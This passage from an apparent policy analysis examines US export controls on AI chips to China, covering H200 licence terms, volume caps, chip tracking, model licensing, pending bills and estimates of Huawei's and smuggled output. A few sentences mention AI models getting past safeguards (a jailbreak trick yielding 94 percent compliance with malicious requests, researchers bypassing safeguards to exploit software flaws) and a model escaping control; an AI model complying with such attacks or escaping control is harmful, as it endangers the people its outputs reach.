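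Patel then offered a better comparison, with enriched uranium. A buyer can use a chip to make or run something that works as a weapon, though the chip itself is not one. Enriched uranium can likewise fuel a power station or, with further enrichment, go into a bomb. In both cases the seller can't tell from the product what the buyer will do with it, and the buyer can change its plans after delivery. Patel also noted that the United States isn't willing to send enriched uranium abroad just because it has a large nuclear arsenal. By the same logic, having more chips than China is not in itself a reason to sell some.

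Huang replied that this was "a chip that they can make themselves". That is a real difference from North Korea, but China can enrich uranium too, and few Americans would take that as a reason to supply its weapons program. His objection holds only if China would quickly replace the chips it was denied.

His point that chips are general-purpose goods is stronger. Companies use AI chips for medicine, translation, design and many other purposes, so a ban on chips blocks far more harmless uses than a ban on weapons material does.

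Patel's own argument implies that chips differ from uranium in another way, which neither man raised. A bomb needs a minimum amount of material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's rule of thumb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form. A country with hundreds of bombs gains little from another 25 kilograms, but Patel's case against chip sales is that every addition helps, even to a country that has plenty.

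Countries do sell each other low-enriched uranium as reactor fuel, with international inspectors checking that nobody diverts it. The comparison between chips and uranium could therefore equally support selling weaker chips under inspection. But inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, while it is much harder to tell from outside whether a chip is training a medical model or a hacking tool.

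Amodei uses a milder comparison in his June essay when he discusses safety rules for American developers. He says that cars, airplanes and drugs are the best analogy for AI at the current stage. Countries sell all three to their rivals. His two comparisons are consistent only if AI becomes much more dangerous while the chips sold today are still running.

### Three aims that people call "risk"

People who favor restricting sales because of "risk" may want to deny China a military advantage, keep American companies ahead commercially, or gain time to make AI safe. Amodei and Anthropic argue for all three. A policy that serves one of these aims can work against another.

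The most prominent aim is military. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Biden-era chip controls were based partly on a belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at most mental work, would gain irreversible dominance. Amodei wrote in 2025 that the goal was to prevent military dominance, and that China should still get the benefits of AI in science and medicine. That goal alone would favor selling AI access to Chinese hospitals and factories but not to the army. But Chinese policy deliberately passes commercial technology to the military. Anthropic points out that the Chinese army already buys commercial systems, including DeepSeek models that it uses to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. So people with a fairly narrow military aim support broad restrictions, because they see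 no reliable way to separate civilian users from military ones.

If the aim is commercial, lost chip sales count directly against restricting them, as Huang says. McGuire and Anthropic answer that selling to China could itself produce what Huang fears, a world that runs on Chinese hardware. Chinese companies currently have too few chips to build large data centers abroad. If they could fill their data centers at home with Nvidia's chips, Huawei could send its own chips to customers in other countries. This would happen only if Huawei made chips that foreign buyers wanted and Chinese companies had enough at home.

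The safety aim differs most from the others because it would use a lead to allow developers to slow down. Amodei (2026) proposed such a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and thought that an extra year or two for research on controlling AI could greatly reduce the danger. Suppose American developers are 18 months ahead and spend 12 of those months testing their models. That is a good use of the lead for safety, but someone who cares only about military advantage would consider two thirds of it wasted. Anthropic argues that a close race makes such caution unlikely, since companies and governments on both sides fear falling behind. It also doubts that Chinese developers would be as careful, citing a US government test that used a common trick for getting round safeguards. A DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests in that test, compared with 8 percent for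 American models.

Safety also requires some cooperation with China, because a Chinese model that escapes control would endanger Americans too. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes Amodei for ignoring the "security dilemma", in which one country's defensive measures look like aggression to another and set off an arms race. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that American pressure on China could disrupt progress towards a global safety framework. Anthropic, however, believes that talks go best when the United States has a large lead.

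Amodei wants to combine coordination with China and "holding the line on export controls" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Some evidence suggests this can work. China's commerce ministry attacked his September essay, but the two governments agreed that same month to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Washington still banned sales of Nvidia's best chips at the time, but it allowed H200 sales, so the hotline is weak evidence that Beijing would cooperate under the full ban Amodei wants.

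### What American developers gain

American developers of AI models gain when their Chinese competitors run short of chips, and unlike Nvidia they lose no chip sales. They may also find it easier to buy chips themselves, since Nvidia has more orders than it can fill. In September 2025, according to Chhabra, Anthropic stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that have majority Chinese ownership. It lost some customers as a result, and it now has little Chinese business at risk if relations with China worsen.

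Huang is not the only critic to point to Anthropic's commercial interests. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quoted a Chinese technology commentator who saw such interests behind Amodei's proposals, though Global Times is a state newspaper with its own side to defend. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf observed that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow and was about to sell shares to the public. Chen reported in *Anthropic CEO denies seeking open-weights ban, outlines national security priorities* (2026) that Amodei had also had to deny that Anthropic lobbied for a ban on open models, which compete with its paid ones.

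Chip controls on China would not burden Anthropic, so Amodei's support for them is weaker evidence than his support for proposals that clearly would, such as admitting outside evaluators and limiting how fast Anthropic improves its own models. McGuire's analysis is more useful because it starts from Nvidia's and Huawei's published product plans, which anyone can check.

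## Selling with conditions

A government can restrict chip sales to China without banning them, by limiting which chips companies may sell, how many, to whom and on what terms. The licence terms for the H200 combine most of these limits.

### The H200 terms

Trump's announcement of 8 December 2025 set the government's price for H200 sales to China, 25 percent. The Bureau of Industry and Security set the other terms in its rule of 15 January 2026. The rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second, provided they were already on sale in the United States when it came out. Both limits are about a third above the H200's own figures, which leaves room for AMD's competing chip, the MI325X. To get case-by-case review, the exporter has to certify that:

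- the sale won't delay any American customer's order for its advanced chips, or take factory capacity away from chips for American users;
- China's total purchases of the product, measured in TPP, won't exceed half of what customers in the United States have received since its launch;
- no military, military-intelligence or weapons program will use the chips, either directly or over a network;
- the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and the exporter has listed any intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran;
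- an independent American laboratory will test samples from every shipment.

The chips also have to be exported from the United States. License applications still face a presumption of denial if the chips would go to China directly from a foreign factory or to a Chinese company's data center abroad. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips go to the United States for testing and then back across the Pacific to China.

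The laboratory can measure a chip's speed, but most of the other terms depend on promises from the companies that want the sale, because nobody can know in advance who will be using the chip three years later. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that chip export controls assume someone can check how buyers use chips after a sale and detect diversion through other countries, but that the controls themselves provide no way to do either. The government can revoke a licence, but that doesn't bring back chips already delivered.

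### Older chips and moving ceilings

The simplest condition is to sell only older or weaker chips, as in Lutnick's "fourth best" proposal. This addresses the worry that China will match the best American systems, and officials can enforce it by checking a chip's data sheet. Its main weakness is that buyers can compensate by buying more of the weaker chips.

A rule based on rank also lets the power of exported chips keep growing, because whenever Nvidia releases a better chip, the fourth best becomes better too, even though the lag in generations stays the same. The H200 rule avoids this problem by setting numerical limits. But a later decision can change them, and the previous limits didn't last long. Between July and December 2025, the best chip the administration was willing to sell went from the H20 to the H200, which has almost seven times the TPP.

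Officials could also tie the export ceiling to what China can make itself. They would estimate the performance of the best chip that Chinese factories produce in quantity and allow exports up to that level, or slightly above it in Lutnick's version. At the end of 2025, Huawei's Ascend 910C would have set a strict ceiling at a TPP of about 12,000. That would have excluded the H200, which Lutnick's version could have allowed.

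A moving ceiling would let American companies compete with Huawei for customers without giving China any chip better than its own. But China could still get far more chips. Suppose it makes 500,000 of its best chips a year and imports two million American chips of the same quality. Every sale would comply with the ceiling, yet China would have five times as many of these chips as it makes. A ceiling on quality therefore makes a sale harmless only if China could also match the quantity.

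The ceiling would also require good information about Chinese factories. Huawei has an incentive to exaggerate its output to impress investors and officials, and Nvidia has an incentive to believe the exaggerated figures.

US regulations already contain a modest version of this idea. For some items used in supercomputers and chipmaking, officials review licence applications case by case if a foreign product does the same job and needs no American licence. The H200 rule is not tied to Chinese production. Its stated aim is to keep China's advanced computing from exceeding American capabilities or supply, a loose standard because it would allow China to match the United States.

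### Caps, approved buyers and American orders first

A volume cap directly limits how many chips a company can sell to a rival. Under the H200 rule, the total number of H200s Nvidia sends to China can be at most half the number American customers have received. If the three million chips that McGuire considered for 2026 had all been H200s, American customers would have had to buy six million.

The cap is stricter than "50 percent" sounds, because it counts only American sales of the same chip. Suppose American customers have bought a million H200s and three million B300s, each about 2.4 times as fast as an H200 at 8 bits. China could then buy 500,000 H200s, about 6 percent of the American total of 8.2 million H200 equivalents. The allowance also stops growing once American buyers switch to newer chips. A chip designed only for China, as the H20 was, would have no American sales, so its allowance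 would be zero.

On the other hand, each additional product comes with its own allowance, and the formula doesn't account for how many chips China already has or what it could do with more. The cap keeps American purchases of each chip ahead of Chinese purchases, but it isn't a measure of what quantity would be dangerous.

Lists of approved buyers are meant to prevent military use, but buyers' promises are hard to check, and chips are interchangeable. If an approved company fills its data center with H200s, it can cancel its order for Huawei chips, and those can go to an army laboratory. The army then has more computing power even though the approved company has kept every promise.

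One condition on buyers may also be stricter than intended. If a Chinese company rents out its H200s, neither it nor its customers may pass on a model trained on those chips to anyone not named in the licence application, unless the bureau agrees. Taken literally, that forbids publishing an open model trained on rented H200s. Yet Huang's argument depends on Chinese developers building open models on American chips and the rest of the world downloading them.

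Giving American buyers priority addresses a different worry, that exports will leave American companies short of chips. The GAIN AI Act, a bill that Congress considered in 2025, would have made this priority law. The H200 rule requires a similar promise not to delay American orders or divert factory capacity. The promise costs the seller almost nothing when factories have spare capacity, but if they are full, a strict reading comes close to a ban, because Nvidia could use the same capacity for its newer Blackwell chips, which are made on a similar TSMC process. To enforce the promise, the government has to judge what would have happened without the Chinese order, and Nvidia knows far more about that than the government does. Serving Americans first also doesn't make the chips that are still exported any less dangerous.

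### A share of the revenue

Washington's share of sales rose from 15 percent for the H20 to 25 percent for the H200. Alongside the H200 rule, the government raised tariffs on imported chips, using the same performance thresholds, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). JD Supra's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* describes broad exemptions for American data centers and start-ups. The tariff can therefore apply to a chip that enters the United States for testing on its way to China, while the same chip bound for a data center in Texas can be exempt. Charging the tariff on import may also get around the Constitution's ban on taxing exports.

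A charge prices a risk if it equals the expected harm. If each H200 in China did $7,500 of expected damage, a $7,500 charge would stop the sales worth less than that and allow the rest. The government's share is instead a percentage of the chip's price. Suppose the H20 sells for $12,000 and the H200 for $30,000. The charge is then $1,800 on the H20, or 76 cents per point of TPP, and $7,500 on the H200, or 47 cents per point. The rate rose from 15% to 25%, but the charge per unit of computing power fell by more than a third.

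A hospital would also pay the same rate as a company that writes software for drones. A charge that rose with total computing power, and rose faster as China's stock of it grew, would be closer to a price on risk, but someone would still have to estimate the harm. Trump justified the sales on economic grounds, saying they would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers", according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

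Sales of $20 billion would bring the government $5 billion, only about a tenth of a percent of federal revenue. Money probably wasn't the original reason for allowing the sales either, since the news that H20 licences were coming preceded the revenue share by a month.

The government's financial interest may matter more later, when officials have to decide whether to stop sales that are already bringing in money. It could also hurt American diplomacy. Washington asks the Dutch and Japanese governments to give up sales of chipmaking equipment for security, and that request is harder to make while Washington takes a quarter of the price of the chips.

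### Renting chips and tracking them

Renting chips to Chinese customers answers the worry that a sale is irreversible. A chip sold to China stays there for its working life, but a rented one can be kept in Malaysia or Texas, where its owner can switch it off if relations get worse or the customer breaks the rules.

Renting out chips gives the owner more control over inference than over training. A customer who loses access can no longer run millions of copies of a model on the rented chips, but keeps any model it has already trained and downloaded. The owner may also not know what the customer is using the chips for. Ansari reports that software could recognize AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but that nobody had systematically tested it on customers who were trying to hide their training. A customer refused by one provider can also split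 its work among several others. Washington has mostly treated renting as a loophole, and since November 2026 data centers that serve Chinese companies on a large scale have needed a licence for their chips, as Morrison Foerster noted.

Smuggling is a separate worry, and chips that report their location are meant to deal with it. The strictest method uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long this takes. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so

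greatest possible distance in kilometers ≈ 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

A reply within 5 milliseconds shows that the chip is within about 500 kilometers of the server. A chip in Shanghai would need at least about 37 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur over fiber. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer. The location check fails if someone extracts the chip's key. A smuggled chip kept offline stops answering, so the exporter knows that it is missing but not where it is. Foreign buyers may also dislike owning chips that report their location to Washington, which would help Huawei.

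The industry has objected partly on grounds of feasibility. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed tracking "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November, Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use its tracking software, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). This makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible. However, tracking does not address chips that China buys legally.

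### Licences for models

In June 2026 the US government extended licensing from chips to AI models. On 12 June Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use its Mythos and Fable models. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. A company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could get past the safeguards and use the models to find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

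A second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June the government lifted the restrictions on both models, which had lasted 18 days (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). In July, Kessler told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

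The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department had said in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export, provided the user received no code or technology. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests many lawmakers thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

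A model that stays on its developer's servers is easier to withdraw than a chip, and the June order showed how quickly access can end. But the order did little to restrain China, because Anthropic had already stopped serving Chinese-owned companies. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) describe in *Sovereign by necessity* how businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. They argue that countries which depend on foreign models now have reason to hedge, for instance with open models, many of them Chinese. For anyone who wants the world to build on American technology, that is a serious drawback of licensing access so broadly.

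### The bills in Congress

Congress is close to making several of these conditions law by attaching three bills to the annual defense bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. The last lawmaker who had to approve the three bills did so on 3 December 2026. House Republicans released the text on 8 December and the House could vote that week, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026).

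- AI OVERWATCH Act: The bill would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It also covers remote access. Senator Jim Banks got it into the Senate's version of the defense bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).
- Chip Security Act: The bill would make the Commerce Department require a way to check whether exported chips have gone astray. In the version that a House committee passed in March, the department could choose periodic inspections instead of location signals, and had up to a year to act. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, or smugglers will have time to prepare.
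- MATCH Act: The bill would press allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Negotiators softened it, so that companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines there instead of facing a complete ban.
- GAIN AI Act: Congress left this bill out of the defense bill in 2025, after Nvidia lobbied against it with support from the White House.

The H200 falls below the Blackwell ban's threshold, so its sales would still depend on licences, which Congress could now block. The ban could end in mid-2028, when Blackwell will be an old chip. Unless Congress extends it, the ban will have worked much like Lutnick's rule, but with a longer wait.

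## How much computing power China would have without American sales

Limits on chip sales achieve little if China can quickly replace the chips it doesn't get. Supporters of the market-first argument assume that it can, or soon will be able to. Estimates of Huawei's production suggest that the company could replace only a small part of a large American sale in the next two years or so. Smuggled and rented chips, most of which are also American, could replace more.

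### Why the amount and the date both matter

The formula for the substitution rate is:

substitution rate after T years = extra computing power obtained elsewhere within T years because of the refusal ÷ computing power withheld

Suppose the United States withholds three million chips that would each have worked for five years. China loses 15 million chip-years of computing if it replaces none of them. If it replaces half on the first day and no more later, it loses 7.5 million chip-years. If it instead replaces none for two years, then gets a million replacement chips at the end of the second, third and fourth years, it is short of three million chips for two years, two million for the third and one million for the fourth. That adds up to nine million chip-years. China therefore loses more when the substitution rate climbs to 100 percent this slowly than when it is 50 percent from the start.

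Since only extra chips count, Huawei's total output is just an upper limit on what it contributes to the rate.

### How many chips Huawei makes

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Lutnick told Congress that China could make only 200,000 advanced chips that year. But when Nvidia lobbied the US government for permission to sell chips in China, it gave officials a report in which it estimated that Huawei would sell a million AI chips in 2025. In the report, which The Wire China obtained, Nvidia also warned that Huawei's stockpile and SMIC's growing capacity gave Huawei "the flexibility to satisfy global AI chip demand".

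Nvidia did no new modeling for the report. It relied on outside estimates, including some from CSIS, Morgan Stanley and the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, and left out the large difference in performance between its chips and Huawei's. McGuire calculated that 800,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs would have 5.3 percent of the processing power of Nvidia's 2025 output. By the same arithmetic, a million would have about 6.6 percent, far too little to supply the world.

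SemiAnalysis thought the Commerce Department's figure was far too low. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) put Huawei's 2025 output at 805,000 chips. (Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, is not the Dwarkesh Patel who interviewed Huang.) But Huawei assembled many of those chips from foreign parts. It had received more than 2.9 million processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, made by TSMC, in violation of export controls. Each 910C needs two, so that was enough for up to 1.45 million chips. China had also stockpiled 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory. Samsung shipped seven million of them in the month between when the US announced its memory controls and when they took full effect.

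The two estimates may therefore partly measure different things. Huawei could assemble 800,000 chips in 2025, but Chinese factories could not have made all the parts. When Patel and colleagues excluded foreign memory, they expected only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026.

McGuire used two scenarios to account for the uncertainty. In his median case, Huawei makes 400,000 chips in 2025, a million in 2026 and two million in 2027. His high case doubles each number. He assumed that Nvidia made 4.5 million chips in 2025 and would make 50 percent more each year. In the high case, Huawei's computing power falls from about 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. In the median case, it falls from under 3 percent to 1 percent. Huawei falls further behind even though its production grows fivefold, because Nvidia's chips improve so much faster. According to Huawei's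 published plans, its main chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, has a lower TPP than the 910C.

A more recent study by Epoch AI, a research group, reached a similar result by adding up the memory available to Huawei from each source. It estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million chips in 2026:

- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, which use a slower kind of memory;
- 430,000 Ascend 910Cs, with memory from the foreign stockpile or from smugglers;
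- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese high-bandwidth memory;
- 80,000 more 950DTs with smuggled memory, a number that Epoch AI calls highly speculative.

The study measures computing power in "H100 equivalents". The H100, the H200's predecessor, has the same processing speed but less memory. Huawei's 1.5 million chips equal 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's 5.9 million equal 23 million. Huawei's total is therefore just under 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the upper end of the uncertainty range.

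These estimates agree partly because they share sources. Epoch AI took its figures for Chinese memory production from SemiAnalysis, so any mistake in those figures would also affect Epoch AI's estimate. But only a very large mistake would change the overall conclusion, because Huawei would need about 25 times its estimated output to match Nvidia's.

### Memory and manufacturing

An AI chip needs both processor dies and high-bandwidth memory, and Huawei is mainly short of memory. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have enough capacity for millions of Ascend dies. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, could make only about two million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in 2026. Each Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so that is enough for about 250,000 chips. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could have made over five million with unlimited memory.

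Huawei's workaround is the 950PR, which has plenty of memory but reads it at only 1.6 terabytes a second, a third of the H200's speed. A model that fills 70 gigabytes would generate about 23 tokens a second for a single user on this chip, compared with about 70 on an H200. The chip suits the early part of inference, when a model processes the user's whole prompt at once and processor speed matters more than memory speed.

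Memory should become less of a problem as CXMT expands. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's computing power with what Huawei would have if it used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. It attributes the gap to two factors: how much usable memory each company has, and how much computing power it gets from each gigabyte.

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

Nvidia's lead over Huawei in memory shrinks from 73-fold to 11-fold in two years. But its lead in computing power per gigabyte more than triples, so Nvidia still produces about 100 times as much computing power in total.

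The processors fall behind because SMIC cannot buy extreme ultraviolet machines. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is moving to. Huawei can make up for this with larger dies, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone chip of 137 square millimeters, of which 70 percent come out working. With the same density of defects, the share of working dies at 800 square millimeters is

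0.70^(800 ÷ 137) ≈ 0.12

or 12 percent. Huawei has kept the dies in the 950 small, at about 400 square millimeters each, probably for this reason.

In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack two layers of processor, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It hopes in 2031 to reach the transistor density of a 1.4nm process without the machines such a process normally needs. The first AI chip to use the technique is due in 2030. Nvidia will probably have stacked processors in 2028, made on a much more advanced process. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

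### Whether electricity can make up for weaker chips

Huang answers figures like these by pointing to China's plentiful electricity, which would let China run more chips but would not increase the number Huawei has. Power isn't what limits Chinese computing, because 1.5 million Huawei chips don't need much of it. At 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling and networking, they would use about 2.3 gigawatts, roughly half a percent of the generating capacity that China added in 2024 alone.

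About two Ascend 950s can do the calculations of one H200, so China would need about six million Ascend 950s to replace three million H200s. Huawei's new system connects 8,192 chips, far more than the 72 in one of Nvidia's racks, and could be very useful for training large models. But connecting chips doesn't reduce the number China needs, because each chip in the system is one that Huawei can't use elsewhere. McGuire calculated that even in his high scenario Huawei could build only about 600 such systems by 2027.

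Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centers. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that it had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the world's largest. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips do less computing per watt.

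### What three million H200s would add

McGuire considered a sale of three million H200s in 2026. Their total processing performance would be

3,000,000 × 15,832 ≈ 47.5 billion

The table divides this by Huawei's estimated output for 2026. McGuire's rows use a TPP of 12,000 for the Ascend 910C and 8,000 for the 950, with output split evenly between the two chips.

| Estimate of Huawei's 2026 output | Total TPP | Years of that output equal to the sale |
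|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median case | 10 billion | 4.7 |
| McGuire, high case | 20 billion | 2.4 |
| Epoch AI, all chips | 13.9 billion | 3.4 |
| Epoch AI, only chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 1.9 billion | 25 |

The last row is the closest to what China could do entirely alone, although it leaves out the 950PR. Chinese production of high-bandwidth memory is also growing quickly, and Epoch AI expects chips with Chinese-made memory to provide just under a million H100 equivalents in 2028. At that rate, the sale would equal a little over three years of output instead of 25.

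Production growth also shortens the time Huawei would need in McGuire's scenarios. In his high case, Huawei's total production from the start of 2026 would equal the computing power of three million H200s by about November 2027. In his median case, it would reach that total in the spring of 2029 if production after 2027 stayed at that year's level.

Two adjustments roughly cancel out. Epoch AI assumes Huawei makes about 80 percent of China's AI computing power, so including Cambricon and other Chinese companies would cut its estimate from 3.4 years to 2.7. But TPP overstates the performance of Huawei's chips. DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C did about 60 percent of the work of an H100, though its TPP is about 76 percent of the H100's.

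TPP also leaves out high-bandwidth memory, which is what China lacks most. Each H200 has six stacks of it, so three million H200s contain 18 million stacks, compared with the 13 million that China stockpiled before the controls. The H200 stacks are newer and hold about twice as much data in total. American rules forbid selling this memory to China separately, but a Chinese company that buys an H200 gets 141 gigabytes of it.

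Huawei's whole 2026 output is equivalent to 29 percent of three million H200s, so its contribution to the substitution rate that year couldn't exceed 29 percent, even if it made every chip in response to the refusal. The true figure must be far lower, because extra demand doesn't get Huawei more memory and it would have sold nearly all of these chips anyway. If a fifth of its output existed only because Washington had refused to sell, the rate would be 6 percent. Huawei could respond by making more 950PRs, since their slower memory is easier to get, but those are a poor substitute for H200s in much of inference.

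The comparison assumes that China would accept the chips, but Beijing has restricted imports of the H200. It therefore shows how much computing power Washington would offer, which may be much more than China would take.

### Smuggled chips

Smuggling can replace lost American sales sooner than new factories can. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimated in *No Red Flags*, using supply-chain data, that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China. If these were all H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling and networking, there would be roughly a million of them. If they were all from the newer Blackwell generation, which does more computation per watt, they could equal around 1.7 million H100s. Either figure is higher than Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's total output in 2026, although the smuggled chips arrived over several years.

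Public trade statistics alone point to at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026, according to Nanos and colleagues. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending there. Most of that mismatch could be innocent, since China records where a product was made and Taiwan records where it went first, and the figures include ordinary servers. The prices are better evidence, because servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, the price of a server full of AI chips. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, $11 billion would buy about 220,000 chips.

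Court cases cover only what investigators have detected. On 8 December 2025, the day Trump announced the H200 sales, the US Justice Department disclosed that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. Some amounts now under suspicion are much larger. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, reportedly made deals with Nvidia worth $12 billion, and some of the chips may have gone to China (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

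The Associated Press' *Jensen Huang concedes that computers with Nvidia’s chips have been improperly diverted* (2026) reported that Huang, who used to deny the smuggling, conceded to senators on 3 December 2026 that smugglers had probably diverted some of Nvidia's chips. The House had questioned him two days earlier, and *Willful blindness* (Curi, 2026) reported that the top Republican there said afterwards that Huang had "recanted" his position on smuggling.

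Smuggled chips count towards the substitution rate more clearly than Huawei's do, because few people would pay a smuggler for a chip they could buy legally. Smuggling also weakens the claim that controls have kept China short of computing power, but it doesn't show that China can manage without American chips. If Washington allowed H200 sales, smugglers would still have customers for the better chips that remained banned.

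### Rented chips

Until November 2026 a Chinese company could also rent the chips it wasn't allowed to buy. Patel and colleagues reported in 2025 that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was renting Nvidia's Blackwell chips from Oracle and Google, and had trained its Seed models in an American company's data center in the United States. Malaysia had become a very large market for Nvidia, partly because Chinese companies could rent chips there.

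Remote access is a good substitute for buying chips when the customer wants to train a model. It works less well for serving hundreds of millions of people in China, because Beijing won't let companies send large amounts of their users' data abroad. A Chinese company could therefore train a model in Malaysia and still be short of chips to run it at home.

BIS (2026) described its new rule as a way to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. In H200s, this is

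12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

or about 214 of Nvidia's B300s, which would fill three racks. By the standards of frontier training this is tiny, since xAI's Colossus had 230,000 chips in mid-2025. It is still enough for serious work. DeepSeek reported that it used about 2.8 million hours of H800 time to train its V3 model in 2024. The H200 calculates at the same speed as the H800, so 758 of them could repeat that training in about five months.

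The limit applies to everything a data center provides to such companies, and Morrison Foerster notes that data centers which share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by splitting a Chinese customer's work across connected sites. The rule also covers changes of use, so an operator that bought chips to serve European customers may need a licence before using them to serve Chinese customers. Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

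The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is. The government considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these five countries. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) lists two important exemptions. Companies headquartered in the United States don't need a licence for the five countries if their suppliers file monthly reports, and the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are exempt from the limit on remote access. ByteDance could presumably still use rented chips to choose videos for TikTok, but its supplier would need a licence before ByteDance could use them to train a large language model.

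Early signs suggest that many data centers in Southeast Asia depended on Chinese customers. Nanos and colleagues describe reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four countries in the region, that data center operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had suspended loans for related projects. The warnings from Tencent and Alibaba about their expansion plans are also consistent with this. If China could easily have replaced the rented chips, the rule shouldn't have caused so much trouble.

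At least one large gap remains. Nanos and colleagues say Chinese companies can still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. They also believe the United States is the largest source of chips re-exported to China.

### How far the shortage depends on policy

China is short of chips partly because of the other export controls, on chipmaking machines, memory and manufacturing abroad. McGuire argues that Nvidia leads Huawei largely because of American controls on chipmaking equipment. Patel and colleagues estimate that unlimited memory would raise Huawei's 2026 output from 300,000 chips to over five million. If they are right, the memory shortage is a major limit on Huawei's output, which could grow quickly once the shortage ends.

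Whether China will replace American chips depends on decisions in Washington, The Hague, Tokyo and Seoul as well as on Chinese engineers. The market-first premise would become much more accurate if those governments sold China everything it needs to make chips, and would stay wrong for longer if they closed the remaining gaps in their export controls.

The export controls on chipmaking equipment have many gaps. Patel and colleagues found that Japan and the Netherlands often adopted new American controls six months late or not at all, which gave Chinese companies time to stock up. ASML could still sell China older machines capable of 7nm production. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. China can also still import most of the tools for bonding chips together, a step that LogicFolding requires. Besi, the leading maker of one such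 tool, got 45 percent of its sales from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27 percent in the first half of the year.

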